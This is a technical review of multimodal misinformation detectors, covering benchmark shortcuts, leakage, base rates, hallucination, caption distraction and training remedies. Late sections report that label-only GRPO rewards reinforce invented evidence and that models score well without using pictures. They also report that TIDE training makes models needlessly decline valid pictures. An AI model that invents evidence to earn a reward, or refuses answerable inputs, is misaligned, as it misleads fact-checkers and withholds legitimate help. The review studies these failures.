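The agent then learned, through fine-tuning followed by GRPO, which of nine tools to call for each post and when to stop. Its reward includes a term for the evidence it cites:

$$R_{\text{evi}} = \frac{|\hat{E} \cap E^*|}{|\hat{E} \cup E^*|}$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the set of tool results that the agent cites and $E^*$ is a reference set. If the reference set has three results and the agent cites two of them plus an irrelevant one, the sets share two of four distinct results, so the term is 0.5. The term counts only if the agent also names the right kind of falsehood. Unlike FactGuard's bonus, it gives the agent a reason to ignore a forgery detector's output when the problem lies in the text.

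The agent decides whether the post is genuine, the text is false, the picture is altered or generated, or the text and picture don't match. Training with the tools raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMFakeBench from 34.3% to 70.4%. That gain reflects all nine tools and the training together, so it is unclear how much of it came from the forgery detectors. The detectors also passed their selection test on pictures from the same benchmark, and they may do less well on pictures from newer generators.

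Even perfect forgery detection is not enough for fact-checking. In EviLens, 2,073 of the supported pictures come from image generators, and a system that treated every generated picture as false would misclassify all 2,073.

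## How far benchmark accuracy carries over to real posts

SNIFFER, which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned to detect out-of-context images, labels 88.4% of the posts in NewsCLIPpings correctly. In *XFacta*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) ran it on posts they had collected from X. It labeled 56.1% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and caught only 41.1% of the false ones. HAMMER, which looks for altered faces and captions, labeled 57.2% of the X posts correctly.

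Some of that loss is unsurprising, because posts on X include kinds of falsehood that neither detector was trained on. But a detector can also score well on NewsCLIPpings and several other benchmarks for reasons that have little to do with checking facts.

### Shortcuts in the picture and the caption

The substitute photograph in a false NewsCLIPpings post rarely fits the caption as well as the original did, so a detector can look for a weak match without checking the facts. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Similarity over Factuality* using CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and gives matching ones similar vectors. A small classifier given only the similarity between the photograph and its caption labelled 80.7% of the posts correctly.

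They then added five more similarity scores that also used the closest picture and the closest text from a web search. The classifier reached 90.0%, slightly more than SNIFFER, which uses a 13-billion-parameter language model. The search results help so much because the true posts come from four large news outlets. A search for a true caption often returns the article it came from, with the same photograph, while a search on a swapped photograph returns something unrelated. The classifier learns that true posts look like their search results, without ever comparing names, dates or places.

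The similarity classifier fails when one of those details is wrong. A year earlier, *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a test set of 1,000 pictures with captions, of which 338 are true. Another 338 are "miscaptioned" photographs, like the Atami one, which Snopes or Reuters had found circulating with a false account of them. The team made the other 324 by putting a true caption beside a similar picture from a Google image search. The similarity classifier was 80.5% accurate at telling the true pairs from the team's mismatches, but 51.2% accurate at telling them from the miscaptioned photographs, of which it caught 12.4%. The median picture-caption similarity was 0.31 for the true pairs and 0.29 for the miscaptioned ones, because people who want to deceive choose a caption that suits the picture.

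VERITE is also designed to prevent detectors from doing well by using only the picture or only the caption. On COSMOS, some models that used only the captions had beaten models that also used the pictures. The VERITE team sampled 200 COSMOS pairs and found that in 41% of them the picture only illustrated a false claim, so the claim alone was enough to judge the pair. In VERITE, each original photograph appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, and each true caption appears once with the right picture and once with a wrong one. A model that uses only the picture therefore gives the same answer for the true pair and the miscaptioned one. Because wording could still reveal which captions were false, the team deleted words such as "allegedly" and rewrote the false captions to match the grammar of the true ones.

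A model can score highly on a Nepali-English benchmark without seeing its images. *NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) pairs each of 545 images with one true and one false caption, and most of the captions are copied word for word from fact-checking articles. A model that read only the captions reached a macro-F1 of 94.65, and the best model that also saw the images reached 94.56. Swapping the images between posts or blacking them out changed at most one of the second model's 228 verdicts.

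Punctuation was a strong clue to whether a caption was true. About 98% of the true captions ended in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, the danda, but only 11% of the false ones did. A simple classifier given little more than punctuation scored 92.5. After Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the two large models, each scored 21 to 22 points lower. Khatiwada recommends publishing text-only and caption-style scores alongside any result on a benchmark of this kind. These scores take almost no extra work to produce, and a high benchmark score is hard to interpret without them.

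### Claims the model has already read

General models such as GPT-5.5 usually aren't trained on a benchmark, so they can't learn its punctuation patterns. But they may have memorized a claim, or the fact-check that settled it, from their training data, a problem researchers call leakage. Their answer then looks the same as a verdict they worked out.

The usual defence is to use only claims that first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and to discard any search result newer than the claim. Braun and colleagues did this for GPT-4o with ClaimReview2024+, the set of recent claims they built to test DEFAME. But a fixed test set offers less protection as newer models are trained on later data. The training data of GPT-5.2 run to the end of August 2025, later than every claim in ClaimReview2024+.

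Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) therefore built *VeriTaS*, a benchmark that gains 1,000 claims every quarter, and they promise to keep adding to it until at least the end of 2028. By the first quarter of 2026 it had 25,000 claims in 54 languages from 104 fact-checking organisations, with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. The process is fully automated. Software collects new fact-checks, recovers the original post where it can, and has language models rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Four models then read the fact-checkers' article and score the claim from −1 (compromised) to 1 (intact), with 0 meaning that it can't be decided. The software averages the four scores, or drops the claim if they differ by more than 1. People who independently scored 204 of the claims reached the same verdict in 97.5% of cases.

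A detector has to give a score on the same scale, and its error is the mean squared difference from the reference:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the detector's score for claim $i$ and $s_i$ is the reference. Calling a fully intact claim fully compromised gives a squared error of 2² = 4, while answering 0 never gives more than 1. A detector would get an error of 0.18 if it completely reversed one of 22 answers and got the rest exactly right.

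Without search, every model did worse on claims newer than its knowledge cutoff. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on text-only claims, so the increase wasn't only due to videos becoming more common over the same years. Scores on older benchmarks therefore overstate how well a model without search will do on the new claims that fact-checkers mostly face.

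The table shows results for the first quarter of 2026, after the training data of every listed model ends. A verdict counts as correct if the model's score falls in the correct third of the scale.

| Model | Error, no search | Error, with search | Correct, no search | Correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
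| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.826 | 0.841 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| DEFAME with Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.282 | – | 88.3% |

Search cut the error of the four newer models by 39% to 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with DEFAME's fixed stages than with a plain search tool, which suggests that a strong model may no longer need the stages. Rothermel helped write DEFAME, so this finding doesn't come from a rival.

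The two Gemini models got 81% of the verdicts right without search, on claims too recent for them to have read about. Using recent claims deals with leakage, but models can still use shortcuts. Some claims are probably implausible on their face, and the origin of the true claims might also matter. Only about 0.3% of fact-checks yield an intact claim, so language models rewrote false claims into true ones to balance the set. Without search, both Gemini models did much worse on intact claims than on compromised ones. Rothermel and colleagues found no noticeable advantage on the rewritten claims, but they concede that a detector trained on such data might learn to recognise the style of those claims.

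The newest scores are from October 2026, when Wang and colleagues tested models on EviLens, the benchmark for their EviScene agent. Judging the pictures without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 reached a balanced accuracy of 72.18 and GPT-5.2 reached 65.84, ten points below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have better judgement, or its training data may cover more of the events. Breaking the scores down by event date would help distinguish these explanations.

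### Mismatches that nobody posted

Xiao and colleagues built XFacta from 2,400 real posts on X, whereas nobody had used the swapped photographs in NewsCLIPpings to deceive people. The posts date from January 2024 to April 2025 and are all newer than GPT-4o's training data. For the 1,200 false posts, the team started with posts that BBC journalists or Community Notes had flagged and kept only those with clear evidence against them. The 1,200 true posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, and the team matched them to the false ones by topic and by the general look of the pictures.

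Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o samples from XFacta and three older sets, first without evidence and then with search results.

| Test set | GPT-4o, no evidence | GPT-4o, with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes and Reuters fact-checks | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| VERITE | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| XFacta | 70.5% | 89.5% |

Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 10 to 21 points lower on XFacta than on the older sets. It also labelled about half of the true XFacta posts as false. Giving it evidence closed most of the gap, as one would expect if the model had relied on memory for the older posts.

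#### Retrieval or reasoning

Xiao and colleagues also used 240 XFacta posts to test whether detectors fail because they lack evidence or because they reason badly about it. When they gave GPT-4o the results of a web search for the caption, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.1%. It recognised 97.5% of the true posts, up from 50.8%, but caught 76.7% of the false ones, down from 90.8%. The drop was largest for out-of-context images, where its detection rate fell from 93.8% to 77.1%. When it was given text from pages found by a reverse image search instead, GPT-4o caught 83.3% of those posts.

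Xiao and colleagues then kept the evidence the same and tried four ways of prompting GPT-4o to reason about it. Accuracy varied by only three points, from 88.3% to 91.3%, whereas adding evidence had raised it by up to 16. With evidence, the small open model Qwen-VL-7B went from 60.8% to between 53.0% and 68.4%, depending on the kind of search, so it often could not use what the search had found. Retrieval seems to limit a strong model's accuracy, while a weak model seems limited by its own ability. This agrees with what happened to DEFAME when its developers replaced GPT-4o with a small model.

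Searching for the caption itself worked better than searching with questions that a language model had written about the post. The questions gave 77.5% at best, and Xiao and colleagues found that most of them only paraphrased the caption. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer agents may well ask better questions.

All the true posts in XFacta come from large news organisations. Other outlets usually report the same stories, so a search easily finds support for them. A resident's own photograph of a flooded street may be just as true but have no news report behind it, and XFacta doesn't measure how often a detector would wrongly flag posts like that.

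### Pictures remade with AI

AI-generated media are now common in the posts that fact-checkers examine, and by the end of 2025 they appeared in more than a quarter of claims in the VeriTaS data. Publishers can also use AI to illustrate or reword genuine news, and detectors are less accurate on such items. *Drifting Away from Truth* (Li, Wu et al., AAAI 2026) tested six detectors on news items with their original photographs and with AI-made versions that kept the meaning. The average F1 fell by 14.8 points with the AI-made versions. Accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 64.4% for GPT-4o-mini, from 88.3% to 72.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 84.3% to 73.5% for SNIFFER. Rewording the captions made much less difference.

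Much of the drop in accuracy was on genuine items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised 89.2% of them as genuine with the original photographs but 53.5% with the remade ones, while the share of false items it caught rose slightly, from 87.5% to 91.4%. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 35.7% of the genuine items with the remade photographs.

Some of these may not be errors. Li and colleagues kept the label "real" because human annotators agreed, in 98.6% of judgements on genuine items, that the new version had the same meaning. But an AI-made picture of a politician at a podium is not a photograph of the speech, and many editors would object to it under a news caption. Some of the drop therefore reflects disagreement about what makes a post true.

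Clear instructions and search tools probably help. In October 2026, GPT-5.5 ran as an EviScene agent and was told not to count signs of AI generation against a picture. It cleared 83.8% of the supported pictures in EviLens, most of which are AI-made.

### Design choices matter less than the training data

Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, ran 3,375 experiments to find out which parts of a detector matter. In their simple design, fixed encoders turn the picture and the text into vectors, and a small classifier gives the verdict. They trained all 225 combinations of five image encoders, five text encoders, three classifiers and three ways of fusing picture and text on each of three benchmarks. Their main measure was macro-precision, which is precision averaged over the labels.

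The choice of image encoder mattered most, with an average gap of 7.5 points between the best and the worst. The classifier came next, at 5.3 points, while the text encoder and the fusion method each made a difference of about two points. The best image encoder was SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained to match images with captions.

Trained detectors scored between 8 and 36 points lower when tested on a different benchmark. Detectors trained on a benchmark called VLDBench scored 52% on MiRAGeNews, the collection of generated news, while detectors trained on MiRAGeNews itself averaged 88%. The differences between designs also nearly disappeared, with SigLIP's lead over CLIP shrinking to 0.2 points. Designs that score differently on one benchmark may therefore do about equally badly on others.

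Sharma and Patil also found that removing the picture lowered the score by 13.4 points and removing the text by only 4.8, the reverse of the Nepali result. Both findings probably reflect the benchmarks more than misinformation itself. The picture mattered most on MiRAGeNews, where traces of AI generation may be enough for a model to answer correctly.

Detectors lose some of their accuracy between benchmarks because the benchmarks' creators mean different things by "false". For *VLDBench*, Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025) collected 31,339 news articles with pictures from 58 outlets, including CNN and the Financial Times. GPT-4o labelled each article as likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and 22 experts reviewed the labels. The resulting label was "likely" for 57.1% of the articles. A detector trained on those labels probably learns something closer to slant than to whether a photograph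 shows what its caption describes.

Sharma and Patil tested detectors with fixed encoders and no large language model, so their ranking of components may not hold for a system like TRUST-VL. But the drop in accuracy between benchmarks seems to be general. SNIFFER scored 32 points lower on XFacta than on NewsCLIPpings, and MIC lost accuracy when only the image generator changed.

### One false post in a hundred

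In most of these test sets, at least half of the posts are false. The share in an ordinary feed is surely much lower, which makes a detector's flag less reliable. The fully trained EviScene agent correctly labelled 78.00% of the refuted pictures and 80.11% of the supported ones. If it did equally well on 10,000 posts of which 1 in 100 is false, it would correctly label 78 of the 100 false posts but mislabel about 1,970 of the 9,900 true ones.

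| | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged as false | 78 | 1,969 |
| Cleared | 22 | 7,931 |

The 1,969 false alarms are the 19.89% of true posts that the agent gets wrong. The share of flagged posts that are really false is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.7800}{0.01 \times 0.7800 + 0.99 \times 0.1989} = \frac{78}{78 + 1{,}969} \approx 0.038$$

or about 4%. On the EviLens test set, where three quarters of the pictures are refuted, the same agent flagged 897 pictures correctly and 75 wrongly, so 92% of its flags were right. The agent is equally good in both calculations, and only the mix of posts has changed.

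The figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and a feed differs from the test set in other ways too. EviLens pictures show documented events or deliberate distortions of them, while a feed is full of pets, meals and opinions, and many posts make no checkable claim. The agent might clear those posts easily, or it might flag them because no source mentions them. We can't tell which from a benchmark. If 1 in 100 posts is false, the agent's false alarms would have to fall from 19.9% of true posts to about 0.8% for even half of its flags to be right.

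Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which detector to use on a feed. On the 240 XFacta posts, GPT-4o was 88.3% accurate when it reasoned through all the evidence at once and 91.3% accurate when it examined each kind of evidence separately. The second method caught more false posts (90.8% against 78.3%) but recognised fewer true ones (91.7% against 98.3%). Xiao and colleagues prefer the second method and call its strictness beneficial. If 1 post in 100 were false, about 10% of the posts it flagged would actually be false, against about 32% for the less accurate method. The 32% estimate is rough because it rests on only two false alarms among 120 true posts, but the strictness still looks like a serious drawback on a feed.

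A platform that labelled posts automatically at the EviScene agent's error rates would mark about 25 true posts as false for every false post it caught. All the false alarm rates in this section are far too high for automatic labelling, and the true posts in these tests are probably easier to confirm than true posts by ordinary users.

The same agent is more useful to human checkers. If they read only the flagged posts, they would find one false post in every 26 instead of one in every 100, though they would miss the 22 false posts that the agent cleared. The agent would help more on posts that users have already reported. If one in five of those is false, about half of its flags would be right. The evidence behind a flag then matters more to the checker than the verdict. With a link to a 2021 news report containing the Atami photograph, a checker can settle the flood post in a minute, whatever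 label the detector gave, if the page exists and matches the detector's description.

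## Invented details from the image or from the model's memory

A detector can give a fact-checker false evidence even before it searches the web. It may describe a shop sign that isn't in the photograph, or give the wrong year for the Atami mudslide from memory. In January 2026, Ai and colleagues called hallucination underexplored in multimodal fake news detection. Many of this year's experiments on hallucination use everyday photographs, medical scans or charts, so they are better evidence of why detectors invent details than of how often they do.

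In September 2026, Zeng and colleagues counted such errors in MIC, their detector for AI-edited details in news pictures. They sorted a small sample of 30 failures by hand.

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| MIC missed an edit to a cultural detail | 11 |
| MIC missed an edit to an object or the scene | 4 |
| MIC gave the wrong country or brand for something in the picture | 9 |
| MIC described a feature that was not in the picture | 5 |
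| MIC described an element that nobody had edited | 1 |

MIC overlooked the edit in half of the failures and gave wrong evidence in the other half. The five invented features make up 17% of the failures, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. If someone edited a Belgian flag into a photograph of a rally in Paris and MIC called the flag German, the verdict "inconsistent" would be correct, but a fact-checker who copied the explanation would publish a mistake.

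### Objects, attributes and relations

A model describing the flood photograph might invent an object (a bridge that isn't there), an attribute (red for roofs that are grey) or a relation (people on a roof when they are standing beside the house). According to *Mirage Probes* (2026), researchers first tested for invented objects, with benchmarks such as POPE and CHAIR, and later for invented attributes and relations.

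The later tests are closer to what fact-checkers need. A photograph of the wrong flood usually contains the right objects, such as mud and broken houses, so the useful clue is a smaller detail like the lettering on a sign. Ai and colleagues point out that models trained to match pictures with text are weak on such details and have trouble with negation, spatial relations and which object has which attribute.

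*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the common explanation for hallucinations: strong expectations about language and statistical biases from training fill in what the picture doesn't settle. MIC's results are compatible with this. Its descriptions of the edited element scored 83.0 for closeness to the reference when the element had appeared in training, and 72.1 when it had not. Unfamiliar elements are also harder to name, so expectations probably explain only part of the gap.

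#### Tying statements to regions

One remedy is grounding, which makes the model attach each statement to a region of the picture. In the scheme that Ai and colleagues set out, the model chooses a piece of evidence $u$, such as an image region or a video frame, at each step $t$ of its rationale:

$$P(\pi_t = u) = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot \nu_u)}{\sum_{u'} \exp(q_t \cdot \nu_{u'})}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the pointer, $q_t$ is a vector for what the model is writing at step $t$, and $\nu_u$ is a vector for piece of evidence $u$. If three regions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

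These probabilities always add up to 1, so the model has to point somewhere even when the picture contains no sign. Grounding of this kind doesn't stop a model from inventing a sign, but a checker can quickly catch the invention by looking at the region and finding no sign there.

Yeh and colleagues applied grounding to misinformation detection by rewarding their detector when its evidence repeats the coordinates of the altered face. The detector could still get the reward if it described that face falsely.

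#### Checking the words with a second model

Jin and colleagues trained two small models to check other models' answers. Each checker receives a picture, a question and an answer. It marks each false passage, assigns it one of 12 error types, and explains how to correct it. For the training data, Gemini 3 Pro marked the errors in wrong answers and inserted errors into right ones.

A checker could find every error by marking the whole answer, so one factor in the reward depends on the number of marks:

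$$r_{\text{count}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(n-m)^2}{m}\right)$$

where $m$ is the true number of false passages and $n$ is the number the checker marked. With four false passages and four marks, the factor is 1. With six marks it falls to $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

When Qwen3-VL-8B received the full diagnosis of its answers, its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 81.2%, and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 33.0% to 50.3%. Less detailed feedback helped less. But the checker is far from reliable at finding the errors, with an F1 of 57.6 when a mark had to overlap the true passage by at least half to count. The tests covered general perception, mathematics, reading text and spatial reasoning, but not misinformation.

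### How the caption changes what the model reports

A detector usually reads the picture together with the caption it has to test. If the words "flash flood in Nepal" lead the model to wrongly report a Himalayan valley in the picture, the detector counts that error as evidence that the post is true.

Showing a model the caption before it describes the picture could make its description much less useful for judging whether a post is true. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model that sees only the picture writes a description that fits the caption for 90% of true posts and 20% of false ones. A fit then multiplies the odds that the post is true by 90/20, or 4.5. If the model sees the caption first and its descriptions fit 95% of true posts and 60% of false ones, a fit multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

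#### Irrelevant captions

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, measured how much a caption irrelevant to the question can distract a model. Each question has four possible answers, and the correct one is visible in the picture but missing from the caption. One question asks for the colour of a flag on a mast in a painting, while the caption describes the abduction of Helen of Troy. A model counts as distracted if it answers correctly from the picture alone but wrongly when also given the caption.

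Captions distracted seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 3.4% to 13.6% of the questions they could answer. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the caption with shuffled words, filler or another picture's caption of the same length, the rate always fell. The distraction therefore comes partly from the caption's content, not just from the longer prompt.

Models that read pictures poorly were the most easily distracted. Zhou and colleagues fitted one line to 70 combinations of model, kind of material, and whether the answer was in the picture or the text:

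$$\text{distraction} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{accuracy}$$

Both quantities are percentages, and accuracy is what the model achieves from the picture or the text alone. The line predicts distraction on 3.6% of answerable questions at 90% accuracy and on 14% at 50% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same relationship within each model when they shrank the pictures. This is a problem for misinformation detection because screenshots and reposts often reduce a picture's resolution.

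They could also predict fairly well which answers would change before adding the caption. For each question they calculated the margin

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - \max_{\text{wrong}} z$$

where $z$ is the raw score the model gives an option when it sees only the picture. A small margin means that the model barely preferred the correct answer. If one picks a question that flipped and one that did not, the flipped one had the smaller margin 87% to 92% of the time, depending on the test set. The caption mostly tips answers that were already close.

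The models' answers became settled between 45% and 89% of the way through their layers. This fits Harwath and colleagues' finding that the first quarter of Gemma-4 12B's layers process a picture almost identically whatever caption comes with it. The early layers may represent the picture well enough while the caption still determines the answer in later layers.

#### Captions that tempt or lie

Zhou and colleagues also had a person write 125 captions meant to distract the models, for example by mentioning a wrong option in connection with something else. The open models had an average distraction rate of 27.4% on these captions, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The Gemini and Claude rates each amount to only 10 to 15 answers, but both models are recent and strong, and the captions were not even false.

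In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) inserted two or three plausible false statements into the captions of scientific charts and asked models to describe the charts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the chart over the caption for 89% of the false statements, Llama 4 Maverick for 74% and Phi-4 Multimodal for 5%. Charts usually have printed labels and values, so a model can check the caption against them. A photograph of a mudslide rarely shows the name of the country, so models may well resist false captions less often with photographs.

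False assumptions were harder to resist than false numbers. On a scale where 1 means that a model always resists, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 on questions that gave a wrong value and 0.63 on questions that assumed a nonexistent part of the chart. Misleading captions often contain such assumptions. For example, "Rescuers search beside the collapsed border bridge" presupposes a bridge, and a model that accepts the phrase may go on to describe one that isn't in the image.

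#### Contrastive decoding and other remedies

Contrastive decoding tries to reduce the influence of the text while the model writes. The model computes the next token's probabilities twice, with the picture and without it, and favours tokens that the picture made more likely. In a simple form, the score of a token $w$ is

$$s(w) = \log p(w \mid V, T) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(w \mid V, T) - \log p(w \mid T)\big]$$

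where $V$ is the picture, $T$ is all the text so far and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model is about to name the style of the roofs. "Nepalese" has a probability of 0.50 with the picture and 0.45 without it, because the caption mentions Nepal. "Japanese" has 0.30 with the picture and 0.05 without. Ordinary decoding favours "Nepalese". With $\gamma = 1$, the scores are about −0.59 for "Nepalese" and 0.59 for "Japanese", so the model writes "Japanese".

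Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation. It also amplifies the model's interpretation of the image, including errors such as a misread smear of mud.

Zhou and colleagues compared it with three other remedies. The table gives the average distraction rate of the seven open models.

| Remedy | Irrelevant captions | Tempting captions | Harder questions from older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
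| None | 7.6% | 27.4% | 2.6% |
| Telling the model the caption may be irrelevant | 8.3% | 29.9% | 2.9% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 12.0% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Contrastive decoding | 5.3% | 22.9% | 2.6% |
| Extra training with LoRA | 3.7% | 13.6% | 1.9% |

A warning in the prompt did not help, and step-by-step reasoning made things worse. This matters for misinformation detectors because many of them reason step by step before giving a verdict. The extra training worked best. It used pictures with the caption removed or with a caption that pointed to a wrong answer, and it lowered accuracy on standard tests by an average of only 0.1 points. These were multiple-choice questions about pictures. Ai and colleagues wrote in January that researchers had not yet fully explored decoding remedies for fake news.

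A simpler option for a detector is to have the model describe the picture before it sees the caption. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as distracted only if the model got it right without the caption. COVE works in roughly this order, first establishing facts about the picture and then comparing them with the caption. The drawback is that the model describes the picture without any help from the caption. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, adding a caption corrected some answers that a model got wrong from the picture alone. Oamen and colleagues found that most models described charts better with a partly false caption than with none.

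### Answers about a picture the model can't use

Sometimes the picture is blank or shows something unrelated, and the model still answers as if it had the evidence. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, call this a mirage, a term from earlier work by Asadi and colleagues. In an ordinary visual hallucination, the model has a relevant picture but adds a false detail. A mirage could occur in a detector when an image fails to load or a sampled video frame is black.

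A model that invents details may still answer correctly, which makes the failure hard to notice. For 46% of the questions in one collection, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the picture.

A milder version occurs when only part of an image is unreadable. Oamen and colleagues blurred single labels in charts, choosing labels that nobody could infer from the rest of the chart, and asked models to read them. In one chart, GPT-5.2 read the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that the chart didn't contain. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of such cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of them, although the two models were almost equally good at describing clean charts. GPT-5.2 mentioned the blur more often when asked for a general description (23%) than when asked directly about the label (8%). Asking a model where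 a photograph was taken may therefore produce more invented answers than asking it to describe the photograph.

#### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving the known answer a high probability. They compare the best possible model that ignores the picture with the best one that uses it. The difference in their average loss is

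$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^* = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$, given the question $Q$ alone or the question and the picture $V$. The right-hand side is the information that the picture adds.

If the captions in a training set make the verdict 95% certain and the picture would settle it completely, a detector that ignores the picture loses 0.29 bits of information about the verdict per post, compared with 1 bit if the captions gave no clue. Captions alone were enough for a top score on the Nepali-English benchmark NEPOOC-M, so training on it would do almost nothing to make a detector use the pictures. If that detector also wrote explanations, it could describe a black rectangle as a flooded street and lose almost no accuracy.

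Training sets also rarely include examples where the picture is missing or mismatched and the answer is "I can't tell". When Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with valid pictures, its mirage rate on unusable pictures rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. SNIFFER and MIC were also trained only on posts with usable pictures. MIC has to answer "consistent" or "inconsistent", so it can't report that a picture is unreadable.

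#### Teaching the model to decline

Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector to match a question with the correct picture and not with others. The second uses LoRA to train the language model on each question four times. The target is the normal answer with the right picture, and a refusal with a blank picture, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

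| Picture shown | What the rate measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, of a different kind | mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, of the same kind | mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | needless refusals | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Across 15 training runs on ten models, the overall mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. These rates come from an automatic judge based on GPT-5.5, which counted more mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower.

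As a side effect, the models also decline valid pictures. In the worst run, InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The runs with the fewest mirages tended to have the most needless refusals. Blurring a valid picture also made a TIDE-trained model decline more often. That is sensible up to a point, but it could rule out many compressed pictures on social media.

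Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the evidence is missing cut its mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then declined to answer for 38.0% of valid pictures. Telling the untrained model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Requiring misinformation detectors to return only a label may have a similar effect.

The hardest case is still a wrong picture that shows the same kind of thing as the right one, such as the flood post, which shows a real mudslide but not the one in the caption. A useful detector would report that nothing in the photograph places it in Nepal and then search for its source, rather than refuse to answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested TIDE on general, medical and document questions. Misinformation systems such as DEFAME can abstain with the verdict "not enough information", but that verdict mainly covers cases where a search failed to find evidence.

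### Wrong or outdated recall

In nine of its 30 failures, MIC focused on the right part of the picture but assigned it to the wrong country or brand. Some of these may be misreadings, since flags and logos can look alike. In others, the model may have identified the emblem's features correctly but linked them to the wrong country or brand. Jin and colleagues note that a second look at the picture can often correct errors of perception, but it won't help if the model links a flag to the wrong country.

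Zeng and colleagues warn that MIC's explanations may contain outdated facts or cultural bias, and that the risk may be greater for regions and languages with little training data. A detector's errors could therefore vary by region. A model trained on many images of Japanese streets and few of Nepalese ones might recognise Atami in a photo captioned as Nepal, but fail to notice that a photo captioned as Japan shows a Nepalese street.

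Even a correct general rule can be a poor reason for a verdict on a particular image. For example, a genuine photograph of a German visitor's placard at the New Delhi protest would break MIC's rule about the languages normally used there. The explanation gives no source for the rule, so fact-checkers have to decide from their own knowledge how strict it is.

GPT-3.5's advice on fake news was also weakest when it relied on facts from memory, so Hu and colleagues left factual reasons out of their detector. The other remedy is to look facts up. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding Wikipedia to MIC, and search roughly doubled DEFAME's accuracy on recent claims. Of the remedies in this section, search has the strongest evidence on misinformation itself, although a model can also misreport the pages it finds.

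### Training that rewards only the right label

Reinforcement learning can strengthen invented evidence if the reward depends only on the verdict. Suppose a model in GRPO training writes four answers about the flood post, whose correct label is "false". One answers "false" because the road markings look Japanese, and another answers "false" because of a Japanese shop sign that isn't there. The other two answer "true". With a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the answer that cites the invented sign as much as the one that cites the real road markings.

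Models can answer correctly without using the image, and this is probably a bigger problem for verdicts than for questions with many possible answers. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 9.7% of a set of geometry problems with blank diagrams. A detector that has to choose between true and false would be right about half the time by guessing at random, with no evidence.

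#### Learning from blank pictures

Zhang and colleagues trained models with GRPO on geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a blank or randomly chosen picture. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. They then tested the models on four visual mathematics benchmarks with normal pictures.

| Training | Average score, 3B model | Average score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
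| GRPO with the right diagrams | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| GRPO with blank pictures | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| GRPO with random pictures | 42.45 | 54.23 |

The 7B model did slightly better when trained on random pictures than on the correct ones, so a higher score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model has learned to use the pictures.

The experiment does not show that such training makes models invent more. Models trained on blank pictures had no clear advantage over normally trained ones when the test pictures were also blank. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned general reasoning, not the invented content. But a detector's reasoning is also its published explanation, and a signal that works equally well without pictures can't be training the model to describe them accurately.

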